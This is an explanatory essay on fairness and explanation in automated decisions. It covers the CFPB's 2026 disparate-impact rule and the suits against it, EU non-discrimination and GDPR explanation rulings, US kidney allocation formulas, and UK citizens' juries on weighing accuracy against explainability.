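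Opponents pointed to another section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers property transactions and the loans that finance them. Like the credit statute, it forbids people to "discriminate" without mentioning effects, yet the Supreme Court held in the same case that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB replied that this section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination. The credit statute's exemptions do not imply that it covers disparate impact, because they permit things that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as asking about marital status for certain purposes. This distinction is reasonable, but the bureau admitted in a footnote that Congress added the appraisers' exemption well after it passed the original section. Because the Court has read such similar words the other way, it is hard to call the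 credit statute's meaning plain.

The Act's legislative history favours the opponents. A Senate committee wrote in 1976 that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", and cited *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case in which the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact. The bureau accepted this as evidence of what Congress wanted but gave it less weight than the Act's text. The case law is thin despite fifty years of practice. Two federal appeals courts have held, with little analysis, that the Act covers disparate impact, and the Supreme Court vacated one of those judgments on other grounds. Two more assumed that it does without deciding the question, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

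The bureau also feared that lenders, unsure how each group would fare, would avoid new policies that could widen access to credit. It thought that the threat of lawsuits pushed lenders to balance their results by race or sex, which may conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The toy lender shows why people disagree about whether there is a conflict. If the lender chooses the second formula because it approves more women, it takes sex into account in making that choice, and fewer men get loans as a result. But the formula would still treat every applicant alike, with no points added or deducted for sex.

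An industry group told the bureau that lenders already have every incentive to lend to creditworthy people, whoever they are. This is a good argument that lenders will avoid policies that lose money. It is much weaker when two formulas are equally profitable, because the lender then has no financial reason to look for the one that refuses fewer women.

Critics were especially concerned about automated models. A court can examine the motives of a manager who picks a rule, but a machine-learning model may give weight to job length simply because it predicted repayment in past data. If nobody meant to exclude women, a law limited to intentional discrimination leaves the refused applicants without a claim. The bureau answered that disparate-impact liability could burden the developers and users of AI models and so hold back models that might expand credit. It added that any gap in protection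 was Congress's choice.

### The objections, the lawsuits and the laws that remain

The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to the change. Opponents included state attorneys general, members of Congress, consumer groups and many individuals, while much of the support came from industry. The CFPB adopted the rule as proposed and responded to the policy objections by writing that "policy cannot override the law". Public opposition is irrelevant if the only question is what a statute means, but the bureau had reviewed the regulation in line with a presidential order of April 2025, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The president's policy preferences therefore counted for more than the public's, at least in the decision to reopen the question.

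According to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by the auditors who report to Congress, the bureau expected the change to benefit some consumers through lower prices, faster applications or more products, but said that others might face reduced legal protections or greater barriers to credit. It also expected lenders to have lower compliance costs and less legal exposure, but lacked the data to quantify these savings.

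Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. A national fair-housing group, a Californian non-profit and two consultancies filed the first in Washington on 27 May 2026. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), they argue that "on the basis of" can describe effects, since the Supreme Court used the same words in *Griggs*. They also note that Congress declined to pass bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. This is modest evidence, because bills fail for many reasons. The plaintiffs say the bureau acknowledged that its rule was likely to increase discrimination. This claim goes further than the effects listed in the auditors' summary. The consultancies have a financial interest in the outcome, because they test lenders' models for bias and say they have already lost work.

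The plaintiffs did not ask for an order to suspend the rule while the case continues, so the rule took effect on 21 July. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog on consumer lending, reports that the two sides will file written arguments until 12 January 2027. It predicts an appeal whoever wins and says the Supreme Court may well side with the bureau. A ruling for the plaintiffs might still not help people whom lenders refuse in the meantime, because the Act protects lenders who follow an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down.

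The National Urban League (a civil rights group) and an association of community developers filed the second lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October. Rouzer (2026) announced it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for one of the organisations representing them. The plaintiffs also object to two other parts of the rule, which narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying and restrict loan programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups. As evidence that discrimination persists, Rouzer cites figures showing that mortgage lenders refuse applicants of colour more often than white applicants with similar credit scores and incomes. This is a reason to keep a strong law, but the change affects mortgages less than any other part of the market.

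The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and, under the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling, still allows disparate-impact claims, so the federal change matters more for car loans, credit cards, personal loans and many business loans. Some state laws also recognise disparate impact, and states can enforce them whatever the CFPB does. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, whose model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The college's default rate, a neutral fact in itself, had worked much like job length does for the toy lender.

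Borrowers' protection now depends heavily on who brings cases. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission, another agency with a role in fair lending, had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reported that fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields. A borrower's protection against a neutral but unnecessary rule may therefore depend on the type of loan and the borrower's state.

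Several lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating the make-up of their applicant pool, which they need to do to check that their policies comply with the other laws. The bureau declined to add this to the rule, saying that guidance on compliance with the credit statute would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority to advise on the other laws.

### Indirect discrimination in the EU and a Finnish credit score

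In the EU, disparate impact is called indirect discrimination, and legislators wrote its definition into the law. A 2000 directive on racial and ethnic origin and a 2004 directive on sex both apply to services such as credit, and they define it in nearly the same words. A neutral rule is discriminatory if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The toy lender's job-length rule would be hard to call necessary once someone had found the alternative formula. Because the definition is in the directives, a European regulator could not remove it by reinterpreting the statute, as the CFPB did.

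Even with a clearer definition, a case can still be hard to win. Refused applicants usually do not know how the lender treats other people, and lenders rarely record ethnic origin, so even a large gap in approval rates can go unnoticed.

The best-known European decision on credit scoring involved the direct use of personal characteristics. In 2015 a man in Finland applied for credit to buy building materials online, and the lender, Svea Ekonomi, refused him although he had no record of missed payments. The lender's score used his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence, and assigned points for each based on statistics about how people in that category had paid their debts. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which ruled in March 2018 that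 the lender had discriminated against him. The tribunal ordered the lender to stop the practice, under threat of a €100,000 fine. It objected that the lender had judged him by other people's behaviour and had not examined his own income or payment history.

Taken literally, that objection would rule out all credit scoring, because even a score based on missed payments relies on what happened with earlier borrowers who had missed payments. The tribunal's position makes more sense as a distinction between what a person has done and what kind of person they are. People can improve their payment record by paying bills on time, but a Finnish speaker can do little about how other Finnish speakers repay their debts. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar position on insurance in the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, when it struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different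 prices based on accurate statistics.

American law would also have stopped the Finnish lender from using sex, because that is disparate treatment. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets a lender consider age in a scoring system that is "demonstrably and statistically sound". The regulation does not allow such a system to count old age against an applicant. Good statistics can thus justify using age in the United States, while the Finnish tribunal objected to relying on statistics about groups.

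The CFPB justified its decision to stop judging lenders by their results for each group by saying that the law should treat people as individuals. The Finnish tribunal relied on the same idea to stop lenders from judging applicants by their group. These positions are compatible, since a law could forbid the direct use of group statistics and still ignore unequal results, but EU law tries to prevent both the direct use and the unequal results.

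### What an American lender has to tell a refused applicant

An American lender must tell applicants its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. These rules apply whether a person or a computer made the decision. Regulation B requires the "principal reasons", and citing internal policies or a low score is not enough. The official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also lets the lender name a factor, such as length of employment, without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

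Complicated models make this harder, because the lender may not know which factors mattered most. In 2022 the CFPB issued guidance telling lenders that an algorithm's complexity did not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it warned them against ticking the closest item on the official sample form when the real reason was something else. Guidance like this is easy to revoke, and in May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents on various subjects. The duty to give reasons is more secure, because it comes from the Act itself and from a part of Regulation B that the April 2026 rule did not change. A lender that cannot tell why its model refused someone therefore has a legal problem with or without the guidance.

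### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

In the EU, the right to an explanation comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). People can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. For years lawyers disagreed about whether that information included an explanation of the individual decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that it did not, partly because the words "explanation of the decision" appear only in the GDPR's preamble, which is not binding.

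Two judgments by the Court of Justice have largely settled the matter for credit scores. In the first, in December 2023, SCHUFA, the main German credit-scoring company, argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise an applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it. The same reasoning could matter for systems like Amsterdam's if the employees who could overrule the computer rarely did so.

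The second judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a woman whom the Court calls CK. A mobile phone company refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the firm gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The score indicated very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

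An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the firm had not told CK enough. The firm provided nothing more, and the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK went to court again, and an expert listed what she should receive. The list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the firm's answer. The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required all this.

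The Court of Justice held on 27 February 2025 that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The firm must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so the Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The expert's list was too technical for its reader, although it might have suited another expert. The Court also held that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it, the position the CFPB took in 2022.

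The Court suggested that the Austrian court could find it a sufficient explanation to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed, but the Court did not require it. A counterfactual may not be enough by itself, since a person could learn that a higher income would have changed the result without learning what other data the firm had used.

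Even within the EU, the GDPR's word for "meaningful" differs in sense between language versions, all of which are equally binding. The Court of Justice of the European Union compared them and found that the Dutch and Portuguese words are closer to "useful", the Romanian one to "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish ones to "significant". The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation should be useful and relevant as well as understandable.

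Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law as a rule denied people access to information that would reveal one. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the applicant may see. This can protect a real secret and still let somebody independent check the company's account. But it is slow, and more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the judgment in Luxembourg, after which the case had to go back to Vienna. American law avoids most such disputes by requiring less disclosure, since a lender can name the factor that counted most without revealing much about its formula.

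### Two notices for the same person

The applicant from the earlier example earns 40,000 a year (now in dollars or euros) and has been in the same job for two years. An American lender could send this notice, followed by a standard statement that federal law forbids credit discrimination and the address of the agency responsible:

> We are unable to approve your application for credit. The principal reason for our decision is: length of employment.

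The Court of Justice did not prescribe any wording, but a European lender that decided automatically could answer a request for an explanation like this:

> A computer program refused your application. It used two facts about you: your yearly income of €40,000 and your two years in your current job. Your score was too low, and a higher income or a longer time in the job raises it. With everything else the same, the program would have approved you if you had earned €50,000 a year or had been in your job for four years. You can give us your view, ask a member of staff to review the decision, and contest it.

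The European answer is more useful to someone who wants to challenge the decision. An applicant who has been in the job for six years can see at once that "two years" is wrong, whereas "length of employment" only indicates where to look for a mistake. The European answer is also better for planning, provided the applicant notices the words "if nothing else had changed" and does not change jobs to get a higher salary.

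Another advantage of the American notice is that applicants learn the reasons for a decision, or at least their right to ask for them, without having to know the law. The GDPR requires companies to tell people about automated decisions, but people usually have to request an explanation of a particular result. The American duty also covers refusals by human loan officers, while the GDPR's right to an explanation does not. The short American form is easy to produce and understand, though it gives applicants little information they can use.

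The EU has now narrowed the second gap. Its new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumers a right to "a clear and comprehensible explanation" whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. The right no longer depends on the decision being fully automated, so a lender cannot avoid the duty by having an employee approve the computer's result. Consumers can also ask for a review of the decision, and a lender that refuses someone after automated processing must tell them that it used such processing. The directive also forbids discrimination in the conditions for getting credit on many grounds, including age and language, which the earlier EU directives on services did not cover. It does not apply to mortgages, which have their own EU rules.

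A woman refused credit could not learn from either notice that the job-length rule turns away more women than men. Each notice describes her own case, and only someone who can compare many applicants can see the unequal effect. In the United States, that person was often a federal examiner. The Finnish applicant had an ombudsman to take up his case.

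## Kidney transplants in the United States: ten years of public argument over one formula

A kidney from a dead donor can go to only one patient, so any rule that favours one person disadvantages another, whereas a lender can in principle approve everyone who will repay. The dispute over kidneys is about whose claim should come first. The fairness measures from the earlier cases are of little use here because they count wrong selections, and almost everyone on the American waiting list, which had 92,696 people on it in July 2012, needs a kidney and would benefit from one.

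Patients can claim priority because they are the sickest, because they would gain the most years from a transplant, or because they have waited the longest. In 2012 the United States used a different principle for each organ, although some philosophers hold that each kind of good has a single principle of distribution. Livers went first to the patients most likely to die while waiting. The lung rule combined that risk with the chance of surviving the first year after surgery, and the kidney rule relied mainly on waiting time.

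The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules for allocating donated organs under a 1984 federal law, and a non-profit contractor, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), has long run the system. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) explains that kidneys that could have worked for decades often went to patients with few years to live, while young patients received kidneys that soon failed and then needed another transplant. Rewriting the kidney rule took from 2003 to 2014, a process the scholar David Robinson describes in *Voices in the Code*, published by the Russell Sage Foundation.

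### The plan to maximise years of life

The committee's first major proposal was called life years from transplant, or LYFT. For each kidney, a computer would estimate how long every patient would live with the transplant and how long on dialysis. The patient with the largest difference would get the first offer. In *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, an interview with his publisher, Robinson says the idea appealed especially to doctors, who felt that one year of life was worth as much as any other.

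In February 2007, hundreds of surgeons, nurses, social workers, transplant recipients and living donors discussed LYFT at an airport hotel in Dallas. Robinson described the meeting at a panel on the book *Voices in the Code* (Hendrix, 2023). A separate auditing body, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, had simulated the plan and presented the results as graphs. People in their twenties would receive 23% of the kidneys instead of 7%, and the share going to people in their fifties would fall by about half. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, said this was unfair because he had looked after himself for decades and the plan would punish him for not having needed a kidney sooner.

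LYFT would also have favoured patients who were otherwise healthy. Those patients were more likely to be white and well off, partly because they had received better medical care.

Robinson attributes much of LYFT's defeat to objections like Grawe's. The committee itself said the plan was too complex. A patient's priority could change sharply from one kidney to the next, and hospitals doubted that they could keep everyone on their lists ready for surgery. Both reasons probably mattered. But the committee was still discussing the plan after Dallas, at a second public forum in January 2009, where people asked for something simpler.

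### Age matching and the age-discrimination objection

In 2011 the committee published the simpler idea of matching patients with donors of a similar age. The best fifth of kidneys would go first to the patients with the longest expected survival. The other kidneys would go first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age.

The federal health department's civil rights office objected. The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 forbids federally funded programmes to discriminate by age, except where age reasonably stands in for something a programme needs to measure but practically cannot. Eidelson (2013) reports in *Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act* that the government advised that a 15-year limit on the age gap between donor and patient seemed arbitrary, because a patient 16 years older than the donor is not very different medically from one who is 14 years older.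 The government accepted age as one ingredient of a survival score, because it stood in for conditions such as heart disease that were missing from the network's data.

Eidelson calls this distinction "an unfortunate triumph of form over substance". A survival score also needs a cut-off, and some patients will miss it because they are slightly too old. More charitably, Eidelson suggests that a medical score may be less insulting to older people than a rule that openly sorts them by age. But the only test under the Act is whether age is a good enough means to the programme's ends, so whether a rule is insulting doesn't matter legally.

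### The rule the board adopted

The network dropped age matching and kept the special treatment of the best kidneys, which it calls longevity matching. Longevity matching requires two scores. The Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI) combines ten facts about the donor, such as age, weight and cause of death. A lower KDPI is better. A kidney with a KDPI of 10% has a higher estimated risk of failure than only 10% of kidneys from the previous year's donors.

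The other score, estimated post-transplant survival (EPTS), ranks the patients. It uses their age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier transplant, and a low score again means longer expected survival. For a patient over 25 who is on dialysis and has neither diabetes nor an earlier transplant, the formula is

score = 0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1)

For a similar patient with diabetes, it is

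score = 0.032 × (age − 25) + 0.216 × ln(years on dialysis + 1) + 1.262

The 20% of adult patients with the lowest scores get priority for kidneys with a KDPI of 20% or less, though a few groups, including children and former living donors, come before them. The remaining kidneys are allocated mainly by waiting time. The new rule also counts waiting time from the start of dialysis, even if a hospital listed the patient years later.

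An example with three invented patients shows how much depends on the rule. The patients live in the same area, are equally compatible with both donors, and have no special priority.

| Patient | Age | Diabetes | Years on dialysis | Years on the list | Years gained from a transplant | EPTS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 28 | No | 1 | 1 | 20 | 0.36 |
| Paul | 52 | No | 4 | 4 | 10 | 1.78 |
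| Ruth | 62 | Yes | 6 | 2 | 5 | 2.87 |

The kidney committee's chair gave the board worked examples in 2013, in Friedewald's *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System*. In one, a patient with a score of about 1.3 is at the 18% mark, so the cut-off for the top fifth is roughly 1.4 and only Nora qualifies. One kidney, from a healthy 25-year-old, has a KDPI of 10%, and the other, from a 45-year-old, has a KDPI of 45%. The ranking for age matching is also assumed to count waiting time from the start of dialysis.

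| Rule | Order for the 25-year-old's kidney | Order for the 45-year-old's kidney |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule: time on the list | Paul, Ruth, Nora | Paul, Ruth, Nora |
| LYFT: years gained | Nora, Paul, Ruth | Nora, Paul, Ruth |
| Age matching, then waiting time | Nora, Ruth, Paul | Paul, Ruth, Nora |
| Adopted rule | Nora, Ruth, Paul | Ruth, Paul, Nora |

Ruth has been ill the longest, but the old rule ignored the four years she spent on dialysis before a hospital listed her. LYFT would put her last for every kidney. Age matching would put her behind Paul for the second kidney because she is 17 years older than the donor. If she were 60, she would be within the 15-year band and come first. The health department considered this kind of result arbitrary.

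Age still matters a great deal under the adopted rule. A 56-year-old without diabetes gets 1.46 points from age alone, which is above the cut-off. In Friedewald's figures, 97% of the candidates aged 18 to 25 were in the top group and nobody over 55 was. This supports Eidelson's criticism, although the effect is limited to a fifth of the kidneys.

The survival score is also a fairly weak predictor. Given two recipients, it correctly picks the one who will live longer about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The committee replied that a model using all the available data would reach only about 71%, and that it was using the score to divide patients into two broad groups rather than to rank them individually. However, an imprecise score can still put patients close to the cut-off in the wrong group.

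Friedewald also showed the board how the proposals had performed in simulations:

| Proposal | Life-years gained annually | Share of transplants going to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing of kidneys | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching and longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching (adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

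The adopted rule's projected benefit was less than a third of LYFT's. Dropping age matching after the legal objection reduced the projected benefit by about 6,800 life-years a year and raised the over-50s' share by six percentage points. Older patients still stood to lose some of their existing share, which OPTN's *Kidney Proposal FAQ* put at more than 60%.

### Who took part and what they changed

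Patients had a formal role in the process. In a talk for the research institute Data & Society, Robinson said that the network's bylaws reserve at least a quarter of the board's seats for transplant candidates, recipients, donors and their families. Patient organisations also attended the 2009 forum. The committee ran more than 50 simulations over the years. During the public comment period in late 2012, UNOS (2012) showed nurses the same comparison of proposals that the board later saw. Anyone who followed the process could see roughly how many life-years each option would save and how much older people would lose under it.

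The final consultation changed much less than the early meetings had. OPTN's *Interim Report to the Board of Directors* (2013) counted 225 responses, of which 121 (54%) supported the proposal. Sixteen comments concerned the survival score, including its accuracy and its use of age, but the committee did not change the score. It did change some details, such as which kidneys require a patient's special consent. The board approved the rule in June 2013, and it took effect on 4 December 2014.

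Nobody opposed giving extra priority to patients who are hard to match, though it was a large departure from equal treatment. These patients have immune systems that would attack almost any donated kidney, often because of a pregnancy, a blood transfusion or an earlier transplant. In 2010, the hardest to match received 0.09 compatible offers a year, compared with about 17 for patients without the problem. The new rule gives them up to 202 points, equivalent to 202 years of waiting. People who had argued for years about age readily agreed that patients should be compensated for this kind of bad luck.

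Robinson acknowledges that the consultation had weaknesses, including haphazard outreach. Grawe heard about the Dallas meeting through a patients' group, and another patient learned of the process because his own kidney doctor sat on the committee. To attend, people had to be able to fly to a hotel in another city and give up a day. Robinson also recounts an email in which the head of UNOS compared public participation to hanging a toddler's drawing on the wall. He finds the remark troubling but thinks the kidney case contradicts it, because the experts wanted a formula that maximised benefit and got a very different one.

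### What happened after 2014

Before the reform, Black patients had waited much longer than white ones. In *Having a Heart (Or a Kidney)*, McCauley, a transplant doctor who later chaired the network's Minority Affairs Committee, recalls telling a 2002 conference that the system was at odds with the Civil Rights Act. After 2014, the gap between racial groups in the monthly chance of getting a transplant narrowed greatly. Robinson attributes this largely to counting waiting time from the start of dialysis, since patients with poor access to doctors tended to join the list late. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but the committee had predicted this effect. It had also refused requests to cap the credit for earlier dialysis, because a cap would have hurt minority patients most. The gain of 8,380 life-years was a forecast, not an observed result.

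Some patients received an inaccurate explanation of the rule. Myers (2014), in *Do the New UNOS Kidney Allocation Standards Discriminate Against the Mature Kidney Patient?*, describes a surgeon who drew four boxes for donors of different ages, crossed out the youngest group, and said that Myers would no longer be eligible for those kidneys. The rule put him behind other people for the best kidneys but did not exclude him. Researchers have since asked citizens' juries how fully a hospital should explain transplant matching.

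In ten years of debate, people almost entirely overlooked geography. The network offered organs first within local zones, and of all the factors that were supposed to be irrelevant, the zone where a patient was listed affected their chances the most. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New York patient who needed a lung, sued because a lung from nearby New Jersey could go to somebody farther from the donor. Within days the lawsuit forced the network to abandon the zones for lungs. For kidneys, OPTN (2019) decided to replace the zones with a circle extending 250 nautical miles from the donor's hospital, and the change took effect in 2021.

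### A formula that made Black patients' kidneys look healthier

The new allocation rule relied on a laboratory formula that was another source of unfairness. Adults who are not yet on dialysis can start earning waiting time once their kidney function falls to 20 on a standard scale. Doctors usually estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove. According to HCPLive's *Rewriting Race-Based eGFR Equation Changed Kidney Transplant Access*, laboratories before 2021 typically reported two estimates, a higher one for Black patients and a lower one for everyone else. They did this because studies had found higher creatinine levels in people who identified as Black.

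Suppose the formula raises a Black patient's estimate by 16%. A white patient with an estimate of 18 can start earning waiting time, but a Black patient with the same blood test gets an estimate of 20.9 and has to wait until their kidneys get worse. The 2014 reform did not solve this, because it credited time on dialysis but not the months or years before it.

The OPTN board banned race-adjusted estimates in June 2022, and the ban took effect a month later. It helped future patients but did not restore the waiting time that existing patients had lost. In December 2022 the board voted unanimously to restore that time. Under UNOS's *Implementation notice* (2023), every kidney programme had until 3 January 2024 to find the Black patients on its list whom the old formula had delayed, apply for corrected waiting times, and notify all its patients. Precious McCowan, a kidney recipient and the mother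 of a donor, helped argue for the change as a member of the kidney committee.

The American Kidney Fund reports that more than 21,000 people had their waiting times corrected, gaining an average of just over a year and a half of credit. The figures come from a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues with a sample of 181,314, summarised in HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026). The policy was associated with about five more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black patients. A kidney specialist quoted in HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates* stressed that transplants for other groups had not fallen. That is encouraging, but if the number of kidneys stays the same, moving one patient up means someone else must wait longer, and a small loss spread over many people is hard to detect.

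The kidney score also adjusted for race, treating a kidney from a Black donor as having about a 20% higher risk of failure than an otherwise identical one. This made the kidney look less desirable. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (2026) records that the network removed donor race and hepatitis C from the formula in October 2024.

### The planned single score

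Under the adopted rule, a patient just inside the top fifth gets priority for the best kidneys, while one just outside it gets none. Since at least 2022, the network has been planning to replace these categories with one composite score for each patient and kidney, an approach it calls continuous distribution.

A composite score makes the weights visible, but somebody still has to choose them, and that choice can reverse the ranking. Nora, Paul and Ruth might score 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2 for expected survival, and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 for waiting. If both count equally, Nora comes first with 0.55, followed by Paul with 0.45 and Ruth with 0.40. If survival counts for a fifth of the total, Ruth comes first with 0.52, followed by Paul with 0.42 and Nora with 0.28.

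A faster simulation algorithm has changed how the committee explores that choice. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) cut the time needed to simulate a year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds, as described in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*. They compared thousands of possible rules and built an interactive website that helps committee members find rules that do better on several goals at once. These tools may also make the debate harder for outsiders to follow than it was in Dallas, where the audience had only a few graphs to understand.

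OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) still described the project as an update, not yet as a proposed policy. Lungs already have a composite score, and the early evidence is mixed. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports higher transplant rates and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, found that more lungs were going to patients out of the official order. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* reports only a correlation between this rise and the introduction of the score.

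Organs other than lungs also go to patients out of the official order. In February 2025, HRSA told the network that its data showed "potentially widespread non-compliance" with the allocation rules (HRSA 2025). If organs often bypass the patients at the top of the list, even a carefully negotiated formula has less influence over who receives them than the public was led to believe.

### Patients the formula never reaches

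Some patients are on the list but cannot receive an offer. In April 2020, during the pandemic, the network told hospitals they could stop offers to a patient by accepting only donors aged 98 or 99 for that patient. In a December 2025 letter, HRSA (2025) complained that the practice had continued long after the emergency and that the advice had stayed on the network's website until at least September 2024.

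Many other patients never join the list. The government grades transplant centres on their results, which gives them a reason to avoid patients who might struggle to get to check-ups or have nobody at home to look after them. Robinson heard one surgeon say, "I can't afford to be a 95% surgeon in a 97% world." The redesign concerned the order of people already on the list, and those outside it had little say in it. Correcting Black patients' waiting times also helped only those already listed.

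Each transplant centre decides whom to list, and a 2025 article in *JAMA* criticised centres for excluding patients and their families from those decisions. OpenNotes' *JAMA Viewpoint Calls for Greater Transparency in Organ Transplant Selection Committees* (2025) explains that the article compared today's selection committees to the "God committees" of the 1960s. The best known was in Seattle, where the doctor Belding Scribner had four dialysis machines and far more patients than they could treat. Scribner let doctors decide who was medically suitable, then asked a group of local laypeople, including a minister, a housewife and a banker, to choose among those patients. The public was appalled when it learned of the arrangement, partly because the committee seemed to prefer men with jobs and families.

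## What people want explained: citizens' juries and studies across cultures

The laypeople on Seattle's committee chose which patients would get dialysis. In February 2019, 36 laypeople in England had a less drastic task, deciding how much accuracy people should give up for a computer system that can explain its decisions. One of their test cases was a system for matching donated kidneys to patients. Laws that give people a right to an explanation, such as the American and European rules on credit, are based on the assumption that people want one. There is fairly good evidence that how much people want an explanation depends on the type of decision, but researchers know much less about whether it also depends on culture.

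### Two juries and four decisions

When the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had to write guidance on explaining automated decisions, it and a patient-safety research centre in Manchester commissioned two citizens' juries. A citizens' jury is a small cross-section of the public that spends several days hearing experts and discussing a policy question before voting. The method suits subjects that most people have never had to think about. One juror told the Jefferson Center, an American organisation that helped run the juries, that AI had been "just something that I knew nothing about, at all".

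*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries, one in Coventry and one in Manchester. Each had 18 members, who sat for five days and received £500. The organisers picked them from 451 applicants to roughly match the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also matched the jurors' attitudes to those in a national survey, so 23 of the 36 began uncomfortable with the idea of computers making more decisions without human involvement. People had to apply to take part, and nearly nine in ten jurors had answered an advert on a job website, although the Jefferson Center calls the selection random.

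Four expert witnesses spoke on the first two days. Two covered data protection law and the tension between accuracy and explanation. Of the other two, Andre Freitas argued for accuracy and Alan Winfield for explanations. The jurors then considered four scenarios: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution.

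Participants chose between the same three invented systems in every scenario. The ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) lists their accuracy levels. System A was right 75% of the time, and anyone could trace all of its reasoning. System B was right 85% of the time, and people could learn which facts mattered but not how they affected the result. System C was right 95% of the time and came with no explanation.

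| Scenario | Jurors who called an explanation very or fairly important | Votes for A (75%, full explanation) | Votes for B (85%, partial explanation) | Votes for C (95%, no explanation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 10 | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 13 | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 24 | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Offender rehabilitation | 26 | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Thirteen jurors thought an explanation mattered in the kidney case, but only three voted for a system that offered one, so at least ten gave up an explanation they valued for greater accuracy. In the offender case, 28 of the 36 jurors accepted a less accurate system to get at least a partial explanation. No juror concluded that AI decisions need an explanation in every context.

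### Why the jurors' answers differed

In the hospital scenarios, jurors wanted a quick and correct result and thought explanations could come later. They also doubted a patient could do much with an explanation, since nobody can change their tissue type. One juror compared a transplant to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". That comparison suits the patient who gets the kidney, but it would not have satisfied Clive Grawe, the traffic engineer in Dallas who wanted to know why a formula would move people like him down the list.

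The jurors thought an explanation would be more useful to job applicants and offenders because it could help them challenge the decision or do better next time. Some jurors also hoped it would prove that the system was not biased, but an explanation of one decision can rarely do that, as the toy lender's job-length rule showed.

The jurors also trusted medical data more than records of hiring or policing. One wrote that accuracy mattered less in the offender case "because the data [are] so subjective anyway". This is a good argument, because an accuracy figure is only as reliable as the records used to calculate it. Doctors can often establish later whether a patient had a stroke, but an employer never finds out how the rejected applicants would have performed.

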